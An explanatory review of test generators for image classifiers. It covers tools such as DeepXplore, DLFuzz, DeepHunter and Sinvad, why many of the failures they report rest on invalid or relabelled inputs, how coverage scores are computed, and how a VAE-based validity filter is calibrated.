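# Invalid inputs among the failures reported by neural network test generators

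## What a reported failure is, and when it counts

A test generator for a neural network is a program that makes new inputs meant to cause the network to give a wrong output. Software engineers have built such programs since 2017, borrowing the idea from fuzzing, an older practice of feeding a program many altered inputs and checking for crashes. Most test generators target image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A run produces a set of pictures that the network got wrong, and the number of these pictures has become the usual measure of a tool. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers on generators and related methods and listed 36 that report this number.

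A generator's failure count can mislead because the tool may alter a handwritten 5 until nobody can read it, or until everybody reads it as a 6, and still log the network's answer as an error. From about 2020 on, several research groups used human raters or automatic filters to check whether the images behind such errors were meaningful. The share judged meaningless ranges from almost none to all, depending on the tool, the images and, above all, on who or what judged them. Most of the networks in these studies are small image classifiers from before 2025.

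### From seed to reported failure

A run starts from a seed, an existing input whose correct label the tester already knows. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes a current tool that uses only seeds the network classifies correctly, since an image it already gets wrong is a known failure. The tool changes a seed (more contrast, fog, rain, motion blur) and passes the result to the network. If the network now gives a wrong label, the tool flags the image as a "corner case" and removes it from the queue. If the label is still correct but the image exercises a new part of the network, the image goes back into the queue for further changes. Otherwise the tool discards it. This repeats for at most 15,000 rounds. An image can return to the queue several times, so its changes can add up.

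A reported failure is a generated input on which the network's output differs from the expected one, before anyone has looked at the input. Testers call whatever supplies the right answer an oracle, and the difficulty of getting that answer is the oracle problem. An oracle is easy to provide for many ordinary programs. For example, a test of a sorting routine can check that the list is in order. But the right answer for a picture is what a person sees in it, and paying people to label every generated picture would lose much of the saving that generators are meant to provide. The tools therefore assume a label, which may be wrong.

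Guo and colleagues describe two ways to test a network when no oracle gives the correct output for a new input. In metamorphic testing, the tester makes changes that should not matter, such as slightly darkening an image, and expects the output to stay the same, so the altered image keeps the seed's label. (For a steering network, which returns an angle, the tool DeepTest allows the error on the altered image to reach a set multiple of the error on the seed.) In differential testing, the tester compares several networks that do the same job. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, start from unlabelled images on which all the networks agree and search for altered versions on which one network disagrees with the rest. They reason that if one self-driving car turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. This reasoning is sensible when a correct answer exists,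 but digit classifiers can also disagree about a grey smear, which has no correct label to show which of them erred.

Reusing the seed's label for the changed input is safest when the change is tiny, but tiny changes explore very little. Pei and colleagues make this complaint about adversarial examples, which are images with alterations too small for people to see. They say that these images stay close to the original, and that with larger alterations a person would have to confirm that the network's answer was wrong. Test generators therefore always have a reason to make larger changes, but the larger the change, the riskier it is to rely on a label that nobody has checked.

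The pictures themselves mostly come from a few public collections:

- MNIST, which 64 of the surveyed papers use, holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, each digit centred on a black background.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers; 16 papers) holds some 600,000 colour images of digits, 32 by 32 pixels, cropped from photographs of house numbers and sometimes showing a neighbouring digit as well.
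- CIFAR-10 (48 papers) holds 60,000 colour images, also 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet (25 papers) is a much larger collection of photographs, whose most popular subset, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes such as "cat" and "pizza".

### Why a classifier cannot turn an input away

A component of ordinary software usually checks whether its input is valid, runs its main logic if so, and otherwise returns an error, as Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) describe in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. For example, a square-root function should raise an exception when given a negative number. A tester who sees that exception learns that the input check works.

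A classifier typically accepts any array of numbers with the right dimensions, without checking whether the input is valid. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals. If it is given a picture of a car, it will return the name of an animal, because all its outputs are names of animals. Dola and colleagues point out that largely the same neurons process valid and invalid inputs, so no separate part of the network handles the invalid ones.

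If the aim is to learn how well a digit classifier reads digits, the test inputs have to be digits. There is still a case for counting it as an error when a network calls a car a dog. Dola and colleagues write the ideal specification as a function that returns either an answer or an error signal, and a network with no error signal fails to meet that specification on every invalid input. But a tester can see this from the network's list of outputs before running any tests, so testing it on ten thousand unreadable digits adds nothing.

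Invalid inputs waste computing time and developers' time, since somebody has to check whether each reported failure is real. Dola and colleagues worry that developers who see too many invalid inputs will stop using the tools. Invalid inputs can also do harm in retraining. Guo and colleagues list 19 studies that retrain the network on generated inputs, with or without the original training data. If a generated picture takes its label from its seed but no longer shows the seed's class, the network is trained on a wrong label.

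### What makes an input valid

Riccio and Tonella define an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. Validity therefore depends on the task. A sharp photograph of a car is invalid for the animal classifier but valid for a vehicle classifier.

The definition relies on human judgment, which works well for digits and pizzas but less well for other kinds of data. Pei and colleagues remark that even a security professional will struggle to tell whether a program is malicious without running it. People also differ over what they can "confidently" read. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two raters and set aside the images on which the two disagreed about validity. This rule is reasonable, but it removes the borderline cases from the count.

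An input can be valid without being realistic. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a digitally altered picture of a dog may look unlike any real photograph but still be recognisable as an animal. Whether such a picture matters depends on the purpose of the testing. Odd pixel patterns that an attacker could insert are relevant to security, but much less relevant to how the network will perform on ordinary photographs.

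Resembling the training data is different from being recognizable to people. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the network's training data, according to some detector. The result depends on the detector, and detectors respond to features that people ignore. MNIST digits, for example, have a completely black background. Some generated digits in Riccio and Tonella's study had faint noise in the background. People read them easily, but automatic checkers rejected many of them as unlike the training set. The opposite happened on ImageNet. Sinvad, a tool that makes images with a generative network, produced images out of familiar textures. The checkers accepted them, but human raters found no real object in some of them.

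An image can be valid and look just like the training data, yet be useless as evidence of an error if it no longer shows the class of its seed. Label preservation means that people still see the seed's class in the generated image. For example, Sinvad generated a clean house number from SVHN seeds showing a 5, but raters read it as a 1. If the network also classified it as a 1, the classification was correct, and the tool logged a failure only because the expected label was still 5.

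A true misclassification, to use Riccio and Tonella's term, is a reported failure whose input is valid and keeps its seed's label. The definition is slightly strict because it excludes some real errors. A network shown the altered digit might have answered 7, which would be wrong on any reading. But someone would have to look at the image and relabel it to find that out, because the seed's label no longer applies.

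### Coverage, the other score

Many generators report a second kind of number, by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage (NC). A neuron is a single computing unit in the network and returns one number for each input. It counts as activated when that number exceeds a threshold, and NC is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. With *N* for the set of neurons, *T* for the set of test inputs and *t* for the threshold:

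$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" in place of "for at least one". The paper's search procedure, which ticks off neurons as inputs activate them, needs the latter. Its worked example, one picture activating 5 of 8 neurons for a score of 0.625, comes out the same either way.)

NC treats a neuron as a switch. *DeepGauge* (2018) proposed a finer score, k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC). For each neuron the tester records the lowest and highest output over the training data and cuts that range into *k* equal sections. A test input covers a section when the neuron's output falls inside it. Writing $S_i^n$ for section *i* of neuron *n*:

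$$KMNC(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \text{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{k \cdot |N|}$$

In this invented example, a network has five neurons, each with outputs between 0 and 1 on the training data. The threshold for NC is 0.5 and *k* is 4, so the sections meet at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The network receives two test inputs.

| Neuron | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Activated by either? | Sections covered |
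|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes | 4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | yes | 1 and 3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes | 1 and 3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | no | 2 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | no | 1 |

Input 1 activates A and C, so NC is 2/5, or 0.4. Input 2 adds B, which raises NC to 0.6. For KMNC, there are 20 sections. Input 1 covers five of them, one per neuron, for a score of 0.25. Input 2 adds two more, which raises the score to 0.35. An input can cover at most one section of each neuron, so a single test scores at most 1/*k*. *DeepGini* (2019) notes that almost all single tests have the same KMNC for this reason, so the score is informative only about sets of tests.

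Neither formula has a term for validity. Suppose a third input is pure static and pushes neuron D to 0.9, while the other four outputs land in sections already covered. NC rises to 0.8 and KMNC to 0.4, so the test set looks more thorough even though the new picture shows nothing. A network's coverage total combines valid and invalid inputs, whereas in ordinary software a rejected input covers only the checking and error-handling code, where a tester can recognize that the coverage came from a rejected input.

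### How studies check validity

The simplest precaution is to keep an altered image only if it stays within a set distance of its seed. The generator DeepHunter limits both the number of pixels that may change and the largest change to any one pixel. Such limits help prevent gross damage, but distance is a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Slightly brightening a picture of a 5 alters nearly every pixel but leaves the digit legible, while closing one small gap in the stroke can make it a 6. Vekariya and colleagues avoid strict limits because these would restrict the fog, blur and lighting changes they want to test. Riccio and Tonella observe that the pixel-altering tools in their study either set no limit or limited only each single alteration, and many small alterations can still add up to a ruined image.

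A validity filter is an automatic checker that accepts or rejects generated inputs, usually by their likeness to the training data. The common kind is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that is trained to compress and rebuild its training data and that rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly. A filter can process thousands of images with no human effort. But it only measures whether an input is out-of-distribution, so it misjudges the noisy MNIST digits and the meaningless ImageNet textures. It also doesn't check whether the class has changed.

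The remaining option is human inspection. Guo and colleagues list 18 studies that check validity automatically and 18 that do so by hand, with ten studies on both lists. These totals overstate how rigorous the checks are. The automatic checks include average distances from the seed and general image quality scores as well as filters. The manual check is often just a few sample images printed in the paper to show that they look natural, which is weak evidence about the thousands of images that a tool may produce. The survey cites only one study, by Riccio and Tonella, for the number or proportion of inputs that people found valid.

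### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two generators, A and B, run for the same length of time on the same digit classifier. A reports 100 failures and B reports 70, so A is clearly better by the usual measure. Human raters then look at every picture.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 100 | 70 |
| Unrecognisable | 20 | 4 |
| Valid | 80 | 66 |
| Valid, but the class has changed | 30 | 3 |
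| True misclassifications | 50 | 63 |

Of A's 100 pictures, 20 are unrecognisable and another 30 are readable digits that no longer show the class of their seeds. That leaves 50 real errors, against 63 for B, so B now ranks above A. A developer would discard half of A's reports but only one in ten of B's.

Comparing published figures requires checking their denominators. Riccio and Tonella give label preservation as a share of the valid inputs, which for A is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 per cent. The figure that matters to the developer is the share of everything reported, which is 62.5 per cent multiplied by the validity rate of 80 per cent, or 50 per cent.

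Now suppose the tester cannot pay raters and instead uses a filter that agrees perfectly with people about which pictures are unrecognisable. The filter removes 20 of A's reports and 4 of B's, so A still leads, 80 to 66. It keeps the 30 digits that changed class because each looks like an ordinary digit.

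## How the re-examined generators make failing inputs

The studies that checked reported failures worked mostly with seven generators, published between 2017 and 2021. DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepConcolic and DeepHunter change the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative network, which produces the image. DeepJanus changes the shape of a digit stored as a line drawing. Dola and colleagues note that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic do not check whether a new input follows the distribution of the training data. To keep inputs valid, the tools rely on limits to pixel changes or on a model of what the images look like, and these safeguards fail in different ways.

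### DeepXplore

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It takes an unlabelled image that all the networks put in the same class, *c*, and picks one of the networks at random. It then alters the image to lower that network's confidence in *c* while keeping the other networks' confidence high. At the same time it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues combine these aims in one score, which the program maximises:

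$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability network *k* gives class *c* for image *x*, *j* is the network picked at random, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the inactive neuron *n*. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms. In an invented example, three networks each give a seed a probability of 0.95 of being a 5, $\lambda_1$ is 1, and the neuron term is left out. The score is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.95, or 0.95. If an altered image gets 0.90 and 0.85 from two networks but only 0.30 from network *j*, the score rises to 1.45.

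DeepXplore finds such images by gradient ascent. The gradient gives, for each pixel, whether a small change would raise or lower the score, and by how much. DeepXplore moves the pixels one step in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the networks disagree. It then records the image as a failure, updates its list of activated neurons and goes on to the next seed.

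The score favours images that the other networks still place in class *c*. This helps keep the digit from changing, provided those networks classify the image as a person would. But the loop stops at any disagreement, whatever the image looks like by then. The printed algorithm also sets no limit on the distance from the seed or the number of steps, so an image keeps changing for as long as the networks agree on it.

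Pei and colleagues do restrict the kind of change, to imitate conditions that a camera might meet:

- The lighting constraint makes every pixel brighter or every pixel darker by the same amount.
- The occlusion constraint confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The program can place the rectangle anywhere.
- The blackout constraint changes several tiny squares and can only darken them, like dirt on the lens. (Riccio and Tonella describe this effect as raising pixel values, but the DeepXplore paper allows only lowering them.)

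None of these caps the total change. An MNIST digit is roughly a white stroke (pixel value 255) on a black background (0), and Pei and colleagues used a step size of 10 for images. If each step brightens every pixel by 10 levels, the background gets lighter while the stroke, already at the maximum, does not change. After 26 steps the whole image is white. Darkening it for 26 steps instead makes it all black. Riccio and Tonella found nearly all-white and all-black images in DeepXplore's output. Blackout carries a different risk on MNIST. Because the background is already black, blackout can only erase parts of the stroke, and an 8 that loses its left side becomes a 3.

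DeepXplore's constraint for Android apps is much safer than those for digit images, where no comparable rule guarantees that an altered 5 is still a 5. To disguise malware from a detector, DeepXplore may only add entries to the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. It may not remove entries or change the code, so the app should still do the same harm and the malware label should still be correct.

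### What Pei and colleagues reported in 2017

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 random seeds per network.

| Data | Task | Failures found for each of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Read digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | Name objects | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Driving video | Choose a steering angle | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files | Detect malware | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
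| Android apps | Detect malware | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

The program produced 24,470 failures from 30,000 seeds, taking about a second per failure on average on a laptop. The image counts come from the lighting constraint alone. Its inputs reached 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen test images, and 33.2 per cent higher than adversarial examples.

The paper reports no check of whether the generated images were still recognisable, though its printed examples are persuasive. In one, a slightly darker photograph of a road makes a driving network turn right, into the guardrail, where it had correctly turned left. Retraining also gives some indirect evidence that the images were recognisable. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated digits, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, to the MNIST training set, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3 per cent more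 than with 100 random or adversarial images. Badly mislabelled or meaningless images would be unlikely to help that much, but 100 digits are a small sample of what the tool produces.

Another of their experiments, run to show the benefit of neuron coverage, also bears on validity. They generated failures from MNIST seeds three times with the coverage term on and three times with it off. With the term on, coverage was little more than one percentage point higher, while the "diversity" of the failures was 19, 30 and 7 per cent higher. They measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its seed, summing the changes to all the pixels. The coverage term therefore pushed images further from their seeds, which helps in a search for unusual inputs but also makes it more likely that the original label no longer applies.

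The number of failures fell by 10 to 14 per cent in the same experiment. Pei and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because they thought the count alone was a poor measure of a tool for vision tasks. They note that anyone can inflate the count by making tiny changes to an image that already fails.

### DLFuzz

DeepXplore's need for several networks is inconvenient when a developer has only one. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed it by comparing a network's answer on an altered image with its own answer on the original. If the two differ, at least one must be wrong, assuming that the picture still shows the same thing. (The wrong one may be the answer to the original image, since DLFuzz doesn't use true labels.)

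For each image, the program first finds the network's preferred class, *c*, and the next *k* most likely classes. It also selects *m* neurons to activate. The defaults are four classes and ten neurons. It then computes the gradient of

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{i} n_i$$

where *c* and $c_i$ stand for the network's confidence in the original class and in its rivals, and $n_i$ for the outputs of the selected neurons. Raising the score moves the image towards the rival classes and activates more of the network. DLFuzz can select neurons that earlier tests activated often, ones they activated rarely, ones with large weights, or ones close to the activation threshold. The choice made little difference in the experiments.

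The program adds the resulting noise to the image, by default up to three times for each seed. After each change, if coverage has risen enough and the distance from the original image is below 0.02, the program adds the altered image to the list of seeds for further changes. If the network's prediction has changed, the program reports a failure.

The published DLFuzz algorithm is somewhat stricter than Riccio and Tonella's account of the pixel-altering tools, in which limits apply at most to single changes. DLFuzz limits the distance from the original image, so a long series of kept seeds cannot drift away indefinitely. But the limit only determines which images the program keeps as seeds. An image just inside the limit can receive more noise, cross it, and still count as a failure. The published average distances between failures and their originals were 0.27 and 0.28 on two of the MNIST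 networks, more than ten times the limit, and between 0.010 and 0.017 on the three ImageNet networks.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on the same three MNIST and three ImageNet networks that Pei and colleagues had used, starting from 20 images per network. On average, DLFuzz reported:

- 339 per cent more failures, ranging from 47 against 20 on a digit network to 89 against 13 on an ImageNet network;
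- changes that were 90 per cent smaller;
- 2.9 per cent higher neuron coverage;
- 20 per cent less time per failure, although it was slower on the largest network, ResNet50.

DLFuzz's lead in failures comes partly from how the tools count them. DeepXplore moves on from a seed image after its first failure, whereas DLFuzz can report several failures from the same image. DLFuzz produced 366 failures in all, about three per seed image, and three noisy copies of one digit may well expose the same weakness.

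Unlike the DeepXplore paper, this one reports a check of the generated images. The tool's developers looked at all 366, found none that had changed identity, and called the changes to the images imperceptible. This is useful evidence for the small-noise approach, but the developers were judging their own tool, the paper describes no rating procedure, and all the images came from 20 originals per network. The developers also retrained three digit networks with 114 of the generated images and improved accuracy by up to 1.8 per cent.

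### DeepConcolic

DeepXplore and DLFuzz look for failures and coverage together, whereas DeepConcolic first builds an input set with high coverage and then searches it for errors. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted its method from ordinary software testing. "Concolic" combines "concrete", which refers to running the program on an actual input, and "symbolic", which refers to treating the input as an unknown and solving for it.

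The tester begins with a list of coverage requirements written as formulas. For neuron coverage there is one per neuron, stating that some input in the set activates it. DeepConcolic then repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the network on the inputs it has so far and notes which requirements they meet.
2. It picks an unmet requirement and the existing input that comes closest to meeting it. (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as ranking the unmet requirements by a heuristic.)
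3. It solves for a new input that meets the requirement, and adds it to the set.

The last step is possible because most of these networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which neurons are on (passing on a number) and which are off (giving zero), the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and a solver can work backwards from a neuron to the pixels. There are too many on-off patterns to try them all (50 neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion), so the concrete runs are used to pick a promising one.

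Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 from two pixels with values between 0 and 1. The seed has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, which gives −0.5, so the neuron is off. A tester looks for the smallest change that turns it on, measuring the size of a change by the largest change to either pixel. Raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount *d* gives −0.5 + 3*d*, so any *d* above one sixth will do. For example, the new pixels could be 0.37 and 0.23. The calculation ensures that the neuron turns on, but it doesn't ensure that the image is still a legible digit.

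Sun and colleagues' tool can reach good coverage from a single starting image, where earlier tools need a larger set. They present this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for validity because each new test can be the starting point for the next. Even if each change is small, the image may look nothing like the original after ten of them.

The check for errors catches some of this drift. A separate program compares each generated image with reference images whose correct labels are known, such as the training data. Sun and colleagues count an image as valid only if it lies within a fixed distance of a reference image, and as an adversarial example if the network also gives it a different label from that reference image. The tester chooses this distance, and a large one can still admit an illegible digit. The check runs only after the set is complete, so images that fail it have already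 counted towards coverage.

In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues make a related criticism of concolic testing in general. They argue that current versions capture the network's behaviour only shallowly because they aim to activate individual neurons.

### DeepHunter

DeepHunter is closer to a conventional fuzzer. It changes images at random and uses coverage to decide which results to change further. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that larger mutations cause more failures but also more meaningless images. Their tool has more elaborate limits on mutations than the other pixel-altering tools.

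It uses eight mutations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four are affine, meaning that they move the picture around (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). An image may go through only one affine mutation in its whole history, because Xie and colleagues expect several in a row to ruin it. Pixel mutations can follow one another, but each result has to pass a test:

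$$\begin{cases} L_\infty \le 255 & \text{if } L_0 < \alpha \times \text{number of pixels} \\ L_\infty < \beta \times 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$L_0$ is the number of changed pixels, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The tester sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. An image passes if very few pixels have changed, by any amount, or if many have changed a little. DeepHunter compares the mutant with the original seed or, after an affine mutation, with the image that mutation produced, so repeated pixel mutations cannot add up beyond the limit.

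The limit can still allow a mutation that changes the digit. With illustrative values of $\alpha$ = 0.02 and $\beta$ = 0.2, up to 15 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may change from black to white. Fifteen well-placed pixels could close the gap in a 5 and make it a 6. Random noise is unlikely to place them that way, but a search that runs for a day makes many attempts. The affine mutations rely instead on the assumption that the chosen range of shifts and rotations never affects what the picture shows.

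DeepHunter picks a batch of images from its pool, favouring batches it has used less often, and samples some of the images to mutate. Images that have changed less so far get more attempts, since they can change more before reaching the limit. The tool records the mutants that the network gets wrong and doesn't mutate them further. The remaining mutants form a new batch, which goes into the pool if the batch as a whole raises coverage, so one odd image can be the reason that a whole batch is kept.

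Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each of six coverage measures on seven networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The total number of failures ranged from about 19,500 with neuron coverage to 54,200 with a measure based on the least active neurons.

One network, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, had no failures with neuron coverage but between 6,100 and 7,900 with each of the other measures. The authors attribute this to neuron coverage having stopped rising after 24 batches. The pool then stopped growing, so every new image was a single mutation away from an existing one, and a single mutation under their limits seldom causes a failure. Most of the failures with the other measures therefore seem to have come from images that had been mutated several times, which are also the images for which the limits matter most. The 2018 paper relies on the limits to keep its images meaningful,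 and the evidence on whether they do comes from later work.

### Sinvad and Feature Perturbations

A tool that alters pixels can only produce pictures close to its seeds. Generative networks can make new pictures that still look natural, because they learn from the training images how to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Small changes to the vector can alter the slant of a digit or the thickness of its stroke, and they usually leave the background clean.

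Kang, Feldt and Yoo published Sinvad in 2020. As Riccio and Tonella describe it, the program adds a random number to one element of a seed's latent vector. The generative network turns the changed vector into an image, and the classifier labels it. The program uses the classifier's probabilities to steer the search towards vectors whose images are closer to being misclassified.

Sinvad can also search for surprising inputs, using a measure from Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They record the outputs of all the neurons for an input and compare them with the outputs for the training images. One version of the measure is a ratio:

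$$\text{surprise}(x) = \frac{\text{dist}_a}{\text{dist}_b}$$

The surprise of a new input is one distance divided by another. The first is the distance from the new input to the nearest training image in the class that the network assigned to the new input. The second is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. If the distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. Surprise coverage divides the range from zero to some upper limit into equal sections and measures the share of them that a set of tests reaches.

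Kim and colleagues saw that this could reward irrelevant inputs. A traffic sign would be very surprising for a classifier of animal photographs but useless for testing it. They therefore count surprise only up to the limit, and advise that test inputs be surprising but not excessively so. The tester still has to choose the limit, and there is no particular reason it should match the point where people stop recognising the picture.

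Feature Perturbations, which Dunn and colleagues published in 2021, changes the outputs of the generative network's first layers rather than the latent vector. These early outputs control large features of the picture, and the later layers fill in the detail. The search again uses the classifier's probabilities to move towards a misclassification. As a safeguard, the tool keeps the generative network's internal values within the range seen during training. Sinvad has no such restriction, and Riccio and Tonella think this is probably why it did worse than Feature Perturbations on some image sets.

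The two tools can produce images outside the input domain because a generative network turns any set of numbers it receives into an image. The space of these sets, called the latent space, may have regions between those for good 5s and good 6s that produce neither digit. Riccio and Tonella attribute the tools' invalid images to such breaks in the latent space.

The bigger problem is that the correct label may change, as when Sinvad turned a 5 into a clean 1. Both tools search for images that the classifier is less and less likely to put in the seed's class, and turning the digit into a different one achieves that just as well as finding a real weakness does. A tool limited to faint noise is very unlikely to do this by accident, but for a tool that can redraw the whole digit, it may be the easiest way to produce a "failure", and one that gets easier as the classifier gets better at telling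 a 5 from a 1.

### DeepJanus

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella themselves published in 2020, converts a digit from pixels into a vector drawing. The drawing stores the digit's shape as curves, each defined by a few control points. DeepJanus moves control points, converts the drawing back into pixels, and gives the resulting image to the classifier.

DeepJanus uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of drawings, changes some of them, and retains those that score best. It selects for drawings that differ from one another and lie near the frontier of the network's behaviour, where a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one. Like Feature Perturbations, it needs access only to the classifier's outputs, not to individual neurons.

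DeepJanus makes every image from a drawing, so it cannot produce background noise or a washed-out digit. Its MNIST images keep the black background and grey-to-white strokes of the originals. Moving a control point can still open the loop of a 6, close the gap in a 5, or pull a stroke into a scribble. DeepJanus also risks producing invalid digits because it searches the frontier, where the classifier's answer flips. If the classifier reads digits well, the shapes there will tend to be ambiguous to people too.

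The method also depends on a good way to draw the subject. Riccio and Tonella reused the MNIST drawings for SVHN because both datasets show digits. But SVHN images are in colour, and the conversion kept only the outlines of the digits, in black and white. For ImageNet they found no suitable representation, so they left DeepJanus out.

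## A generative filter applied to DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic

DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic restrict how an image may change, but none of them has a model of what a digit looks like. In 2021 Dola and colleagues ran the three tools on classifiers for MNIST and SVHN, then passed the generated images through a separate filter to find out how many were invalid. The filter was built on a variational autoencoder (VAE), which provided the missing model. They chose one tool from each of three families in an earlier survey: tools that make changes specific to the subject matter, fuzzers, and tools that solve for inputs.

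In Dola and colleagues' results, "invalid" means that the filter rejected the image as unlike the classifier's training data. Nobody checked whether people could read it. They argue that nobody can guarantee a classifier's accuracy on such images, because it was trained on too few like them. They also sketch a "defensive" network with a filter in front of it, which returns an error for unfamiliar images. Rejected images never reach the classifier in that system, so it makes sense to leave them out of the tests. But a postal scanner without such a filter still has to read a 5 written on grey paper, even if the image is unlike its training data.

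### How the filter scores an image

Riccio and Tonella call this filter DAIV, for Distribution-Aware Input Validation. Its VAE learns from the same images as the classifier. One half, the encoder, compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from that list. The score comes from An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*. Their decoder gives a range of plausible values for each pixel instead of a single value. Scoring a picture takes four steps:

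1. The encoder turns the picture into a set of bell curves, one for each number in the compressed list.
2. The program draws one number from each curve.
3. From these numbers, the decoder works out a mean and a spread for every pixel.
4. The program calculates how probable the original picture is, given those means and spreads.

The program repeats the last three steps several times and takes the average, which An and Cho call the reconstruction probability:

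$$RP(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x \mid \mu_l, \sigma_l)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *L* is the number of draws, and $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the pixel means and spreads from draw *l*. Familiar pictures get higher scores than unfamiliar ones.

The spread makes the filter much stricter about some pixels than others. In an invented example, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one pixel lies in the background of an MNIST digit and another on the edge of a stroke. Every training digit had a black background, so the decoder gives the background pixel a mean of 0 and a spread of only 0.05. Handwriting varies at the edges of strokes, so the edge pixel has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25. If a test generator brightens both pixels to 0.2 above their means, the edge pixel becomes about a quarter less probable than it would be at its mean, while the background pixel becomes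 about 3,000 times less probable. The score multiplies such factors across all the pixels, so a faint grey haze behind a legible digit can lower it drastically.

### Choosing the threshold

The filter also needs a threshold, a score below which it rejects a picture. When pixel values are continuous, the score is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the number of pixels and how widely they vary. Pictures therefore do not fit well with An and Cho's argument that a probability makes the choice of threshold more objective because 1 per cent means the same for any data.

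Dola and colleagues set the threshold using a second dataset to represent invalid inputs. Its images must have the same dimensions as those in the classifier's dataset but show different things. They used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, for SVHN. They scored the test images from the classifier's dataset and the second dataset, tried a range of thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure.

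The F-measure combines two proportions. Precision is the share of rejected images that really come from the invalid dataset, and recall is the share of the invalid dataset that the filter rejects. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The chosen thresholds gave these results:

| | MNIST filter | SVHN filter |
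|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for invalid inputs | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| F-measure | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Real digits rejected | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Stand-ins accepted | 1.42% | 6.19% |

For SVHN, these rates mean that the filter rejected about 625 of the 26,032 real house numbers and accepted about 619 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Of the 10,006 images it rejected, 9,381 were from CIFAR-10, so precision and recall are both 94 per cent.

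Dola and colleagues do not mention a separate set of images for measuring these errors. For SVHN, they also tried several VAE designs and kept the one with the best F-measure, so CIFAR-10 helped to choose both the network and the threshold. This probably makes the error rates too low, but only slightly, because there are tens of thousands of images.

A bigger concern is that the threshold depends on which dataset represents invalid inputs, a choice that Riccio and Tonella call critical. Suppose nearly all digits score above 60 and nearly all clothes score below 20. Any threshold between 20 and 60 then separates the two almost equally well, so a few stray images determine which one has the highest F-measure. But a digit with some added noise might score 40, and the filter would accept it with a threshold of 30 and reject it with a threshold of 50.

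### Three tools on eight networks

Dola and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers and four SVHN classifiers. Three of the MNIST classifiers were the LeNet networks from the DeepXplore experiments, with 52, 148 and 268 neurons, and the fourth was a 1,300-neuron network from the DeepConcolic paper. All four classified about 99 per cent of the ordinary test digits correctly. The SVHN classifiers were larger, with between 2,248 and 28,884 neurons, and were about 95 or 96 per cent accurate. None of the three tools supported SVHN, so Dola and colleagues added that support themselves.

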